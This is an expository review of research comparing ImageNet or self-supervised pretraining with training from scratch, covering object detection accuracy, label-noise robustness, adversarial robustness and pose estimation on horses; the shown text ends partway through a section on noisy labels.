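# Pretraining versus training from scratch: effects on robustness and uncertainty

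## The two ways of training and what is compared

Pretraining means training a neural network on one dataset before training it on its intended task. Training from scratch starts the network directly on that task, with random weights. By the late 2010s most computer vision researchers pretrained by default, usually on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) challenged this default, arguing that an object detection network trained from scratch becomes just as accurate if it trains for long enough. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) largely accepted the point about accuracy but argued that pretraining has other benefits, including making networks more robust to wrong labels and bringing their confidence closer to their accuracy.

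### Weights, features and confidence

A classifier assigns an input, here mostly an image, to one class from a fixed list. A neural network does this with layers of arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in those layers, often tens of millions of them, are its weights. Most of the layers turn the pixels into a shorter list of numbers, the features. The last layer, the head, combines the features into one score per class. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network's answer is "cat" with a softmax confidence of 67%. This arithmetic does not guarantee that answers given with 67% confidence are right 67% of the time.

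Training sets a network's weights. The network classifies a small batch of labelled examples, a loss function measures how far its outputs are from the labels, and gradient descent shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate controls the size of the shift, and one pass through the whole training set is called an epoch. Researchers then measure accuracy on a test set they kept out of training.

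A network trained from scratch has to learn everything from the target data, including how to detect edges and textures. Fine-tuning instead starts from the pretrained weights, usually with a new random head, since the old one scored classes that the new task does not have. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, point out that both procedures minimise the same loss and differ only in their starting weights. A large network can fit its training data in many ways, and the starting weights influence which of them gradient descent reaches. Pretraining can considerably improve even plain accuracy. Kumar and colleagues cite a case in which pretraining on ImageNet photographs, without their labels, raised the accuracy of a standard network (ResNet-50) from 94% to 98% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in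 ten classes.

Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, while lightweight fine-tuning changes few of them. At the extreme, a linear probe freezes the features and trains a single linear layer on top. Kumar and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with linear probing on ten pairs of datasets in which some of the test images differed in kind from the training images. Full fine-tuning was more accurate on the familiar kind (85% to 83%) but less accurate on the shifted kind (59% to 66%). They attribute this to the randomly initialized final layer, which forces large early corrections that alter the features of the training images more than those of other images. A result about pretraining therefore also depends on how the pretrained network is used, and Hendrycks and colleagues tuned the whole network.

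### Three kinds of pretraining

In supervised pretraining, the network learns from human labels to sort ImageNet's photographs into 1,000 classes. The researcher then discards the 1,000-way head and keeps the rest of the network. Both the 2018 and 2019 studies used this method. A known drawback is that the network can discard information it doesn't need to predict the pretraining labels, even if a later task would need it.

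Self-supervised pretraining learns from the inputs alone, and one of its two recurring forms is contrastive learning. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that makes two altered views of each image by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. A batch of N images yields 2N views, and the network must find each view's partner among the other 2N − 1. The details of the alteration are critical. Crops of one photograph tend to share their colours, so without colour distortion a network can match views by colour and learn little else.

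The other form hides part of the input. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) cut each image into patches, remove 75% of them at random and train the network to reconstruct the missing pixels. Training for the language model BERT hides only 15% of the words. Images need a higher share because neighbouring patches resemble each other, so a network could fill small gaps by extending lines and textures.

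Image-text pretraining uses captions as its training signal. The best-known example is CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how it was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. One network encodes the images and another encodes the texts. Given a batch of N pairs, the two networks learn to identify the N true pairings among the N × N possible ones. CLIP can then classify images without training on the target task, by comparing an image with the written names of the classes.

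CLIP adds outside data by design, and ImageNet pretraining adds it whenever the target is a different dataset. Self-supervised pretraining can be done with or without outside data. For example, contrastive learning on ImageNet followed by fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 adds more than a million outside images, without using their labels. Because self-supervised methods need no labels, they can also run on the target task's own inputs, which is called in-domain pretraining and adds no outside data. If in-domain pretraining helps as much as ordinary pretraining, extra data cannot be the whole explanation for the benefit.

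In-domain pretraining often raises accuracy. The masked autoencoder raised a large network's accuracy on ImageNet from 82.5% to 84.9% using only ImageNet's own images. In *Are Large-scale Datasets Necessary for Self-Supervised Pre-training?*, El-Nouby, Izacard and colleagues (2021) pretrained on the photographs of COCO, an object-detection dataset, and detected objects in it better than after supervised ImageNet pretraining in a comparable setting. The method they built on, BEiT, converts image patches into a vocabulary of visual words with a tokenizer taken from the image generator DALL-E, which had already been trained on a large outside dataset. To avoid relying on that outside data, they used a vocabulary of randomly chosen training patches instead, which worked equally well (75.3% against 75.2% on a species-recognition test). For text, *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining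 Corpora* (2022) compared pretraining on a task's own texts with pretraining on a standard corpus 10 to 500 times larger. The smaller in-domain corpus gave better results on seven of ten classification datasets with one type of model and on five with another.

The benefit of in-domain pretraining varies a great deal. In *Selfie* (2019), an early masked-image method, the gain on image classification became small once every available image also had a label. The gain was much larger for a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, when it read greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures as one long line of pixels. *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (Coser, Zollo and colleagues, 2026) found that pretraining raised its accuracy from 50% to 72%, closely reproducing the earlier result in *Never Train from Scratch* (Amos, Berant and Gupta, 2023). The earlier paper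 also tested S4, a network designed for long sequences, on the same pictures, and its accuracy rose from 88.7% to 89.4%. A network whose structure already suits the task seems to gain less from pretraining.

### The recurring datasets

Most of the experiments draw on a handful of image collections.

| Dataset | Images | Labels | Usual size in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 training, 10,000 test | one of 10 classes | 32 × 32 |
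| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 training, 10,000 test | one of 100 classes | 32 × 32 |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million training | one of 1,000 classes | 224 × 224 |
| Downsampled ImageNet | the same images, shrunk | one of 1,000 classes | 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 |
| COCO | 118,287 training, 5,000 validation | place and type of each object, about 7 per image | about 800 × 1333 |

CIFAR-100 is the harder of the two small datasets, with 500 training images per class compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. Downsampled ImageNet exists largely to provide a pretraining set at CIFAR's resolution. It also shares many subjects with CIFAR-10, especially dogs and birds, so pretraining on it partly trains the model for the target task. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore ran control experiments with 153 related classes removed.

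### Four problems that test accuracy can hide

Label noise means wrong labels in the training data. For example, a gardening website that asks visitors to name the plants in photographs will collect many wrong labels. High accuracy after training on clean labels does not guarantee high accuracy after training on noisy ones, because a large network can memorise wrong labels, and does so if it trains for long enough.

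Class imbalance means large differences in the number of training examples per class. A clinic's archive may hold thousands of pictures of ordinary moles and a few dozen of a rare cancer. If 99 in every 100 test pictures show moles, a classifier that always predicts "mole" is 99% accurate but never detects the cancer.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a weather forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain, it should rain on about eight in ten such days. Accuracy counts only whether the top answer is right, so two networks that give identical answers have the same accuracy, even if one is 99% confident and the other 80%.

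A network may also receive inputs from outside the data it learned to classify, called out-of-distribution inputs. For example, a dog-breed app given a picture of a sofa will still name a breed, sometimes with high confidence, because its softmax outputs add up to one whatever the picture shows. Testing the app only on pictures of dogs would not reveal this problem.

Two networks that are equally accurate on clean test data can probably still differ in these four respects. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed. On the clean test images, every copy's accuracy was within a fraction of a point of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard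 deviation of 2.4 points. They also fine-tuned ten pretrained networks to detect eye disease in retinal photographs, again changing only the random initialisation. Two of these networks were calibrated almost identically on the four types of camera in the training data but quite differently on a fifth.

So networks with equal accuracy can still differ in other ways. Comparing one pretrained network with one trained from scratch proves little, because two runs of the same recipe can also differ. A comparison needs at least several seeds per recipe.

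### What a fair comparison holds equal

The easiest condition to meet is using the same architecture on both sides. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (2026), which compares networks that classify recordings of brain activity, pairs each pretrained network with one that has the same layers and head but random weights. Both train on six amounts of labelled data, while the validation and test sets stay fixed. Even when the architectures match, small technical details can favour one side. Many object detectors contain batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network using averages over the current batch and works badly when batches are small. A fine-tuned detector can avoid this problem by reusing the averages from pretraining, but a randomly initialised one has none to reuse. He, Girshick and Dollár used the same substitute for batch normalisation on both sides.

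Training length is harder to match. A network trained from scratch needs more epochs on the task, so stopping both networks at the same early point would mostly measure the pretrained one's head start. He and colleagues therefore compared about 24 epochs of fine-tuning on COCO with about 72 from scratch. The 2019 study also trained longer from scratch, for 100 epochs against 5 to 50 of fine-tuning, depending on the experiment. But it used a different learning rate for each side and, in most experiments, applied dropout, a technique against overfitting, only when training from scratch, so the two sides differ in more than their starting weights. The difference in training length could matter a good deal where labels are wrong, because a short schedule leaves less time to memorise them.

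Tuning effort is the work of choosing learning rates, regularisation and other settings. If the network trained from scratch is poorly tuned, pretraining looks more helpful than it is. Tuning it well can take considerable work, and in the masked-autoencoder experiment the network trained from scratch needed strong regularisation to reach 82.5%. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) searched the same grid of settings for both kinds of network on seven datasets. This does not guarantee a fair comparison, since the best settings for one kind may lie outside the grid. In that study, pretraining helped, most visibly where training sets were small, but it did not consistently narrow the gaps between subgroups.

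The total amount of data is the condition people disagree about most. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) calls its own comparison with a pretrained network unfair because that network had learned from an extra 1.2 million labelled images. The size of the difference also depends on the unit used to measure it. In the 2018 study, 100 epochs of ImageNet plus fine-tuning come to about 131 million images, counting repeats, against 8.5 million from scratch. Because COCO's images are much larger, the totals in pixels are nearly equal, at about 9.4 trillion against 9.1 trillion. Once one network has been pretrained, a comparison can't match both the number of epochs on the task and the total amount of data.

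In-domain pretraining uses no outside data, but it still takes more computing than training from scratch. Coser and colleagues ran 200 epochs of pretraining before 100 of fine-tuning, three times as long as they trained the scratch baseline. Two checks make this less of a concern. Coser and colleagues got a large part of the gain on the CIFAR-10 task from only 10 epochs of pretraining, and Amos and colleagues still found significant gains when both methods had the same computing budget.

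The remaining condition is equal final accuracy, which the question requires but which often does not hold in practice. A difference in accuracy can look like an improvement in something else. For example, a network that is right 98% of the time can be overconfident by at most two points on average, and one that is right 94% of the time by at most six, so a better calibration score may reflect little more than better accuracy. In studies of noisy labels or rare classes, the outcome is itself accuracy after training on flawed data, so the two recipes should instead perform equally well when trained on clean, balanced data.

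## Accuracy with and without pretraining

In their 2018 study, He and colleagues tested whether pretraining raises accuracy in object detection, where a network must find every object in a photograph, draw a box around it and name its class. They used Mask R-CNN, a standard detector that also traces each object's outline. Its largest part, the backbone, is an image classifier without its classification head. In most of their experiments, the backbone was a ResNet with 50 or 101 layers. It started with either weights pretrained on ImageNet or random weights.

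The detectors' scores are average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100. A predicted box counts as correct if it names the right class and overlaps the true box enough, where overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct. AP averages precision as the confidence threshold falls and the detector finds more of the objects. The COCO benchmark's version also averages over the classes and over ten overlap requirements from 0.5 to 0.95. For scale, the winners of COCO's 2017 competition reached 50.5.

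### Catching up on COCO

Training from scratch needed only two changes to the standard recipe. First, He and colleagues replaced batch normalisation, because a detector's large images leave room for only two per GPU. They used either group normalisation, which computes its averages within each image, or synchronised batch normalisation, which pools the averages of all eight GPUs. Second, they trained for up to 540,000 iterations of 16 images each, whereas researchers normally fine-tuned Mask R-CNN for 90,000 or 180,000. They ran all the extra iterations at the initial, high learning rate, because training longer at low rates often led to overfitting.

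The table gives the AP of the predicted boxes on COCO's validation images.

| Iterations | ResNet-50, from scratch | ResNet-50, pretrained | ResNet-101, from scratch | ResNet-101, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 36.8 | 40.3 | 38.2 | 41.8 |
| 270,000 | 39.5 | 40.8 | 41.0 | 42.3 |
| 360,000 | 40.6 | 40.9 | 41.8 | 42.3 |
| 450,000 | 40.7 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 41.9 |
| 540,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 42.2 |

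At 180,000 iterations, pretraining seems to add about 3.5 points. At 540,000 that advantage is gone, and training from scratch leads by 0.2 and 0.5 points, differences small enough to treat as ties. The other settings came from a recipe tuned for pretrained networks, which if anything put the networks trained from scratch at a disadvantage.

The result held for other architectures. A much larger network, with about four times the computation of ResNet-101, reached 50.9 AP from scratch and 50.3 with pretraining. VGG-16, an older design that can do without normalisation layers, reached 35.2 from scratch and 35.6 with pretraining. Networks trained from scratch led by 0.8 to 1.0 points when positions had to be more precise, with a predicted box overlapping the true one by at least 0.75. In locating the joints of people's bodies, which also requires precise positions, they drew level at 180,000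 iterations, without extra training. He and colleagues suspect that classifying photographs teaches a network little about where things are, so pretraining helps less with tasks that depend on position.

### How much data training from scratch needs

He and colleagues then shrank the training set. With 35,000 images, even the pretrained network overfitted under the settings chosen for the full dataset. They searched for better settings using the pretrained network and applied the same ones to the network trained from scratch. This choice again favoured pretraining. They did the same for the smaller sets.

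| Training images | From scratch (AP) | Pretrained (AP) |
|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

With 10,000 images, the network trained from scratch still caught up, but it needed 220,000 iterations, while the pretrained network needed 60,000. It stopped catching up somewhere between 10,000 and 3,500 images. With 1,000 images, it eventually fitted its training set as closely as the pretrained network did but detected objects poorly in other images, so slow optimisation was not the cause of the gap. Tuning its settings separately raised its score only to 5.4.

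Training from scratch also fell short on PASCAL VOC, an older detection dataset with about 15,000 training images. The pretrained detector scored 82.7 after 18,000 iterations, while the one trained from scratch scored 77.6 after 144,000 and did not improve with more. Training from scratch had matched pretraining with only 10,000 COCO images, but a VOC image contains 2.3 labelled objects on average, compared with about seven in COCO. VOC therefore has roughly 35,000 labelled objects, between the roughly 25,000 in 3,500 COCO images and the 70,000 in 10,000. He et al. suspect that having fewer objects and fewer categories (20, compared with 80 in COCO) has a similar effect to having fewer images.

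"Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training" concludes that ImageNet pretraining is unnecessary given enough target data and computing power, but that it still saves time and helps with small datasets. This conclusion is narrower than the study's reputation suggests. The study also included no experiments with classification as the target task, where pretraining by classification should help more. It acknowledges that very large pretraining sets had significantly improved image classification but added only about 1.5 AP to detection on COCO.

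### The 2019 reply and its common design

Hendrycks and colleagues accepted that training from scratch can catch up, and extended the point to "traditional tasks such as classification", which the 2018 study had not tested. But they argued that training for longer no longer makes up for the lack of pretraining when some labels are wrong, because the network memorises the errors. They also disputed the claim that pretraining does not necessarily reduce overfitting, which they thought was true for accuracy but not for calibration. They reported gains from pretraining on all four problems that test accuracy can hide, and also against adversarial attacks.

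All these experiments pretrain on Downsampled ImageNet, and the target is usually CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The calibration and out-of-distribution detection experiments add a third target, Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 ImageNet classes at 64 × 64 pixels. Hendrycks and colleagues removed those 200 classes from the pretraining data so that the network would not be trained on them in advance. The networks are Wide ResNets, a ResNet variant with more channels in each layer. Most have 40 layers at twice the standard width, and those in the adversarial experiment have 28 layers at ten times the standard width.

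In the typical comparison, the network trained from scratch trains for 100 epochs at an initial learning rate of 0.1, with dropout switching off a random 30% of signals. The pretrained network is fine-tuned for 10 epochs at 0.001, without dropout. Fine-tuning instead takes 20 epochs on Tiny ImageNet, 50 in the class-imbalance experiment and 5 in the adversarial one. Some label-noise runs use a learning rate of 0.01.

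### Adversarial pretraining

The adversarial experiment is the clearest case of equal accuracy on clean images but unequal performance elsewhere. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. Hendrycks and colleagues let the attacker change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which is hard to see. An ordinary network has almost no defence against this. The one they tested classified 96.0% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones.

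The standard defence, which Madry and colleagues developed in 2018, is adversarial training. For a network f with weights θ, an image x, its label y and a loss L, the training problem becomes

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], where no entry of δ exceeds 8/255 in size.

The inner part is a search for the most damaging alteration δ, and the outer part adjusts the weights to withstand it. In practice, the attacker approximates the inner maximum in small steps. Each step computes how the loss depends on every pixel value, shifts each value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and cuts back any change beyond the limit. Hendrycks and colleagues used 10 steps in training and 20 in testing.

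Adversarial training from scratch leaves a large gap between training and test accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network classified 100% of attacked training images correctly but only 45.8% of attacked test images. Some researchers had suggested that closing this gap would require far more data from the target task. Hendrycks and colleagues instead trained a network adversarially on Downsampled ImageNet, then fine-tuned it adversarially on CIFAR for five epochs.

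| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from scratch | 96.0% | 0.0% | 81.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, from scratch | 87.3% | 45.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Adversarial pretraining and fine-tuning | 87.1% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 33.5% |

Clean accuracy barely differs between the two adversarially trained networks, so a general improvement in classification cannot explain the gains of 11.6 and 9.2 points under attack. The gains also depend little on pretraining images that resemble the target classes. In smaller networks, removing the 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy under attack by 1.04 points. The pretrained features were already robust before any tuning on CIFAR. When Hendrycks and colleagues adversarially tuned only the last layer, accuracy under attack reached 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1%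 on CIFAR-100, slightly higher than that of the networks trained from scratch.

Pretraining gave substantial robustness only when it used an untargeted attacker, who accepts any wrong answer. Pretraining without an attacker gave no substantial robustness, and neither did pretraining with a targeted attacker, who pushes each image towards one chosen wrong class. Adversarial pretraining exposes the network to more than a million additional attacked images, so the experiment cannot separate the value of pretraining from the value of extra adversarial data.

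Many published defences have failed under stronger attacks, so later tests of the pretrained CIFAR-10 network are important. An outside researcher, Marius Mosbach, attacked it with 100 steps and 1,000 random starting points per image, which reduced its accuracy to 52.9% on a sample of 1,000 test images. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has since tested it with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, some of which use the network's internal workings and others only its outputs. According to *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, AutoAttack gives lower and more reliable scores than most original evaluations did. Under AutoAttack, the pretrained network is 54.92% accurate, almost 11 points above the 44.04% of Madry and colleagues' network, which was trained from scratch. Their clean accuracies are 87.11% and 87.14%, respectively. Madry and colleagues' network is slightly deeper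 and no narrower, so network size does not explain the result.

The pretrained network later lost its lead, and in April 2026 it ranked 60th of 99 CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench. The top network, trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images, reached 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% on clean images. Some of the improvement comes from larger networks, but a network with the same architecture as the 2019 one reached 67.73% under attack using 20 million synthetic images, which RobustBench does not count as extra data. A 2022 network with the same architecture as Madry and colleagues' reached 57.81% without synthetic images. Better training from scratch had therefore added almost 14 points to the old baseline, more than adversarial pretraining did in 2019. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists 28.42% for the pretrained network and 42.66% for the leader. Leaderboard entries differ in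 too many ways to show how much pretraining would add to the newer training methods.

### Known horses and new horses

An experiment on images of horses also found that networks with ordinary ImageNet pretraining and networks trained from scratch performed equally well in some conditions but not in others. In *Pretraining boosts out-of-domain robustness for pose estimation*, Mathis, Biasi and colleagues (2019) trained networks to mark 22 body parts, such as the nose, elbow and hip, on racehorses. Their dataset has 8,114 labelled video frames of 30 horses. They trained on frames of ten horses, then tested on other frames of the same ten and on frames of the other 20. They did this for three random choices of the ten training horses. They measured error as a fraction of the distance from the horse's eye to its nose, which is about 30 centimetres.

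Mathis and colleagues trained the pretrained networks for 30,000 iterations and those without pretraining for 180,000. To give training from scratch its best chance, they chose the learning rates for both that worked best on unseen horses. With about 1,470 training frames, the networks trained from scratch closely matched the pretrained ones on familiar horses, but on new horses they stopped improving early and never caught up. For the stronger architectures, pretraining roughly halved the error. With only about 160 training frames, the larger networks trained from scratch did worse than the pretrained ones on familiar horses too.

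Training from scratch matched pretraining on familiar horses with fewer than 1,500 frames, although 3,500 COCO images were too few. Parity was easier to reach on the horse test because each horse's video lasts only four to ten seconds, so test frames of familiar horses closely resemble training frames. Parity on such a test is therefore weak evidence of how the models compare on other horses. Even a pretrained ResNet-50 placed 99.8% of body parts accurately on familiar horses but 81.3% on new ones, where an accurate placement had an error within 30% of the eye-to-nose distance. COCO's evaluation could not have shown this difference because it does not separate familiar individuals from new ones.

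MobileNetV2s, small networks designed for phones, generalised to new horses about as well from scratch as with pretraining. Pretraining also had mixed effects on accuracy with damaged images. Mathis and colleagues added 15 kinds of corruption to the frames and recomputed each network's normalisation averages for the corrupted images. Pretraining cut a ResNet-50's error from 1.09 to 0.26 under simulated fog, but only from 0.97 to 0.82 under random pixel noise. It increased one MobileNetV2's error from 0.50 to 0.67 on images blurred as if through frosted glass.

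### Where pretraining still raises accuracy

Later work on detection strengthened the 2018 result for large datasets and weakened it for smaller ones. In *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training*, Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues (2020) used a larger backbone, EfficientNet-B7, and trained every network until more training stopped helping. They also varied data augmentation, which randomly alters training images to add variety to a dataset. On all of COCO, with only flips and crops, pretraining raised AP from 39.2 to 39.5. With their strongest augmentation, which also distorted the images and rescaled them to between half and double their original size, pretraining lowered AP from 44.3 to 43.3. With a ResNet-50, contrastive pretraining on ImageNet, which is self-supervised, lowered AP from 41.1 to 40.4, as did supervised pretraining.

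The effect reversed as the labelled data shrank. With half of COCO and the strongest augmentation, pretraining still lowered AP slightly, from 39.6 to 38.8. With a fifth, about 24,000 images, it raised AP from 30.7 to 33.3. A better pretrained backbone, trained with an additional 300 million unlabelled images, raised it to 35.9. He and colleagues had found parity with both 35,000 and 10,000 images, so the number of images above which pretraining stops helping is not fixed. Zoph and colleagues used a larger network, a better pretrained starting point and stronger augmentation, any of which could have moved the threshold.

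Pretraining is still close to indispensable for tasks with very little data. Zoph and colleagues also trained networks to label every pixel of PASCAL VOC photographs, using only about 1,500 training images. The average overlap between predicted and true regions was at least 85% for their pretrained networks, but 41.5% without a good pretrained starting point.

Where pretraining lowered accuracy, the ImageNet photographs could still help to raise it through self-training. In this method, a detector first learns from COCO, then labels the ImageNet photographs, and a new detector learns from both sets. This raised AP by 1.3 points on the full dataset, with the same augmentation under which pretraining had lowered it by a point. Zoph and colleagues think that classification can teach a network to discard information about position that a detector needs, whereas self-training uses the same images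 to train the network on detection. He and colleagues' results on precise boxes and joints are consistent with this explanation. Pretraining still made training between 1.3 and 8 times faster.

The results for classification are different. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) compared fixed pretrained features, fine-tuning and training from scratch on 12 classification datasets with 2,040 to 75,750 training images each. According to Mathis and colleagues' summary, networks that did better on ImageNet also did better on the other datasets. Better architectures alone could explain this, but in Mathis and colleagues' horse experiment, the stronger architectures generalised worse without pretraining.

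The claim that pretraining hardly affects accuracy is doubtful for CIFAR-10, the main dataset of the 2019 study. Kumar and colleagues give an example in which pretraining raised accuracy from 94% to 98%. Even in the mildest version of Hendrycks and colleagues' own class-imbalance experiment, pretraining cut the error from 15.8% to 7.2%. CIFAR's 50,000 labelled pictures also contain fewer labelled objects than 10,000 COCO images. The comparison is rough, since a box carries more information than a class name, but it suggests that CIFAR may be too small for training from scratch to match pretraining as it did on COCO.

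The 2026 results of Coser and colleagues on CIFAR-10, and of *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* on small training sets, are consistent with these findings. The claim that pretraining adds little accuracy is therefore well supported for detection with at least tens of thousands of densely labelled images, provided that training is long and the test images resemble the training images. It does not hold for small datasets, and for classification on CIFAR it holds mainly under adversarial training. The 2019 results on wrong labels and rare classes may therefore not meet the condition that pretrained and from-scratch models are equally accurate on clean, balanced data.

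## Learning from wrong labels

He et al. compensated for the lack of pretraining by training for longer. Hendrycks et al. replied that this fails when some training labels are wrong, because the network eventually learns the errors too.

### How a network memorises wrong labels

*ChronoSelect* (2025), a paper on training with noisy labels, reports that early experiments showed a network can fit a whole training set even when every label is random. Arpit and colleagues then found in 2017 that networks first learn simple patterns that hold for many correctly labelled examples, and only later fit the labels that contradict those patterns. Thousands of correctly labelled cat pictures push the weights in similar directions, so their effects add up. Fitting one cat labelled "ship" takes longer because the network has to learn something peculiar to that picture.

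Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, followed this process in a small network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with some of the labels changed. After each epoch, they counted how many of the mislabelled training images the network assigned to the true digit and how many to the wrong label. As the network assigned more of these images to their wrong labels, its predictions carried more information about those labels.

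Baygorrea and Gomes also checked that the network was memorising individual labels rather than learning a pattern in the errors. They drew new wrong labels for the test images using the same random rule. The network's predictions carried a lot of information about the wrong labels in its training set but almost none about the new ones.

To show how memorisation harms a network, Hendrycks and colleagues changed 60% of the labels in a training set to wrong classes. As training continued, their Wide ResNet began to fit the wrong labels, and its test performance declined. They thought pretraining might help because a pretrained network needs only brief fine-tuning, which can end before the network has memorised much.

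In the image experiments on pretraining, networks generally learned the correct pattern first and lost accuracy as they memorised wrong labels, but this does not always happen. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks that learned arithmetic from partly wrong answers fitted the wrong answers first. They were trained on the whole training set at every step instead of on small batches, and in that setting a wrong label can produce a larger correction than a right one. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models learned addition from examples that included errors such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. They memorised the wrong answers but still solved new sums almost perfectly.

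### The corruption matrix and the area score

Hendrycks and colleagues added wrong labels to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 artificially, following a matrix C. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that an image of class i ends up with label j. For K classes and a corruption strength s between 0 and 1,

C = (1 − s)I + s11ᵀ/K,

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and 11ᵀ is a K × K matrix of ones. In other words, each label stays as it is with probability 1 − s. Otherwise, a random draw from all K classes replaces it.

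For example, CIFAR-10 has K = 10 classes. At s = 0.8, a picture of a cat keeps its label with probability 0.2. Otherwise it gets a random label, which adds 0.08 to the probability of each of the ten classes. The row for cats therefore contains 0.28 under "cat" and 0.08 under each of the other nine classes. Only 72% of the labels are wrong, because a random draw sometimes picks the right class. "Cat" is still the most common label for cats, so a network can learn the correct pattern. At s = 1, every entry is 0.1 and the labels contain no information about the images.

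Hendrycks and colleagues trained a network at each of 11 strengths, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They joined the 11 test errors with straight lines and measured the area under the resulting curve. If e(s) is the test error at strength s, then

area = 0.1 × [e(0)/2 + e(0.1) + e(0.2) + … + e(0.9) + e(1)/2].

This score is roughly the average test error over all strengths, so lower is better. At s = 1, a network without trustworthy labels performs at chance, misclassifying about 90% of CIFAR-10's test images, which alone adds 4.5 points to its score. The score also mixes accuracy with robustness, because it includes e(0), the error without noise. A more accurate network will tend to have a lower error at every strength, and so a better score, even if noise harms it just as much as any other network.

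| Training | CIFAR-10 (area, %) | CIFAR-100 (area, %) |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 28.7 | 55.4 |
| From scratch, with Forward correction | 25.5 | 52.6 |
| Pretrained, without correction | 15.9 | 39.1 |

Forward correction, which Patrini and colleagues developed in 2017, estimates C from the noisy data and uses the estimate to train the network to predict clean labels. It lowered the area by 11% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on CIFAR-100. Pretraining without any method designed for noise lowered it by 45% and 29%.

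Better accuracy on clean data cannot explain most of the CIFAR-10 gain. Pretraining lowered the area under the error curve by 12.8 points, but if it had reduced error equally at every noise strength, the reduction could not have exceeded the network's error on clean images. In the adversarial experiment, a larger network trained normally from scratch misclassified only 4% of clean test images, and the smaller network in the noise experiment may make a few more mistakes. This reasoning does not rule out the same explanation for CIFAR-100, where the larger network misclassified 19% of clean images and pretraining lowered the area by 16.3 points. However, Hendrycks and colleagues report that the pretrained networks' errors rose more gradually as the noise increased, which is more direct evidence of robustness.

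They repeated the experiment with a different architecture, the All Convolutional Network. Pretraining lowered its area from 23.7 to 14.8 on CIFAR-10 and from 46.5 to 41.0 on CIFAR-100. They also pretrained the Wide ResNet on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, and obtained areas of 19.3 and 49.5, respectively. Removing the 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 gave an area of 14.5, slightly better than the 15.9 with all classes. Having fewer relevant classes should not help, so the difference of 1.4 points may be variation between runs.

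The benefit of pretraining on CIFAR-10 was fairly stable, between 8.9 and 14.2 points in every version. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 16.3 points to less than 6 when either the architecture or the pretraining data changed. Much of the original CIFAR-100 gain may have depended on the similarity between ImageNet's classes and CIFAR-100's. The experiment with removed classes did not test this.

A more serious weakness is that the training schedules differed. The pretrained networks were trained briefly at a low learning rate, so they had little opportunity to memorise the wrong labels, whatever their starting weights. A better comparison would have included a network trained from scratch but stopped before it memorised those labels.

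### The same number of epochs on noisy labels

In *Pre-Train To Gain*, a preprint revised in 2026, Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025) gave pretrained and from-scratch networks the same ten epochs of training on the noisy labels. For their main method, in-domain pretraining, they first trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on CIFAR's own training images using SimCLR, a contrastive method in which a network matches two altered views of each image. They also tried starting from ImageNet weights. Their noise changes labels only to wrong classes, so a noise rate of 80% means that 80% of the labels are wrong, which corresponds to s = 0.89 in the 2019 formula.

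The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10's clean test images, averaged over five seeds.

| Wrong labels | From scratch | ImageNet weights | In-domain SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.3% | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| 20% | 80.4% | 87.3% | 86.5% |
| 40% | 73.0% | 81.9% | 82.8% |
| 60% | 59.5% | 74.0% | 77.5% |
| 80% | 27.3% | 33.7% | 57.2% |

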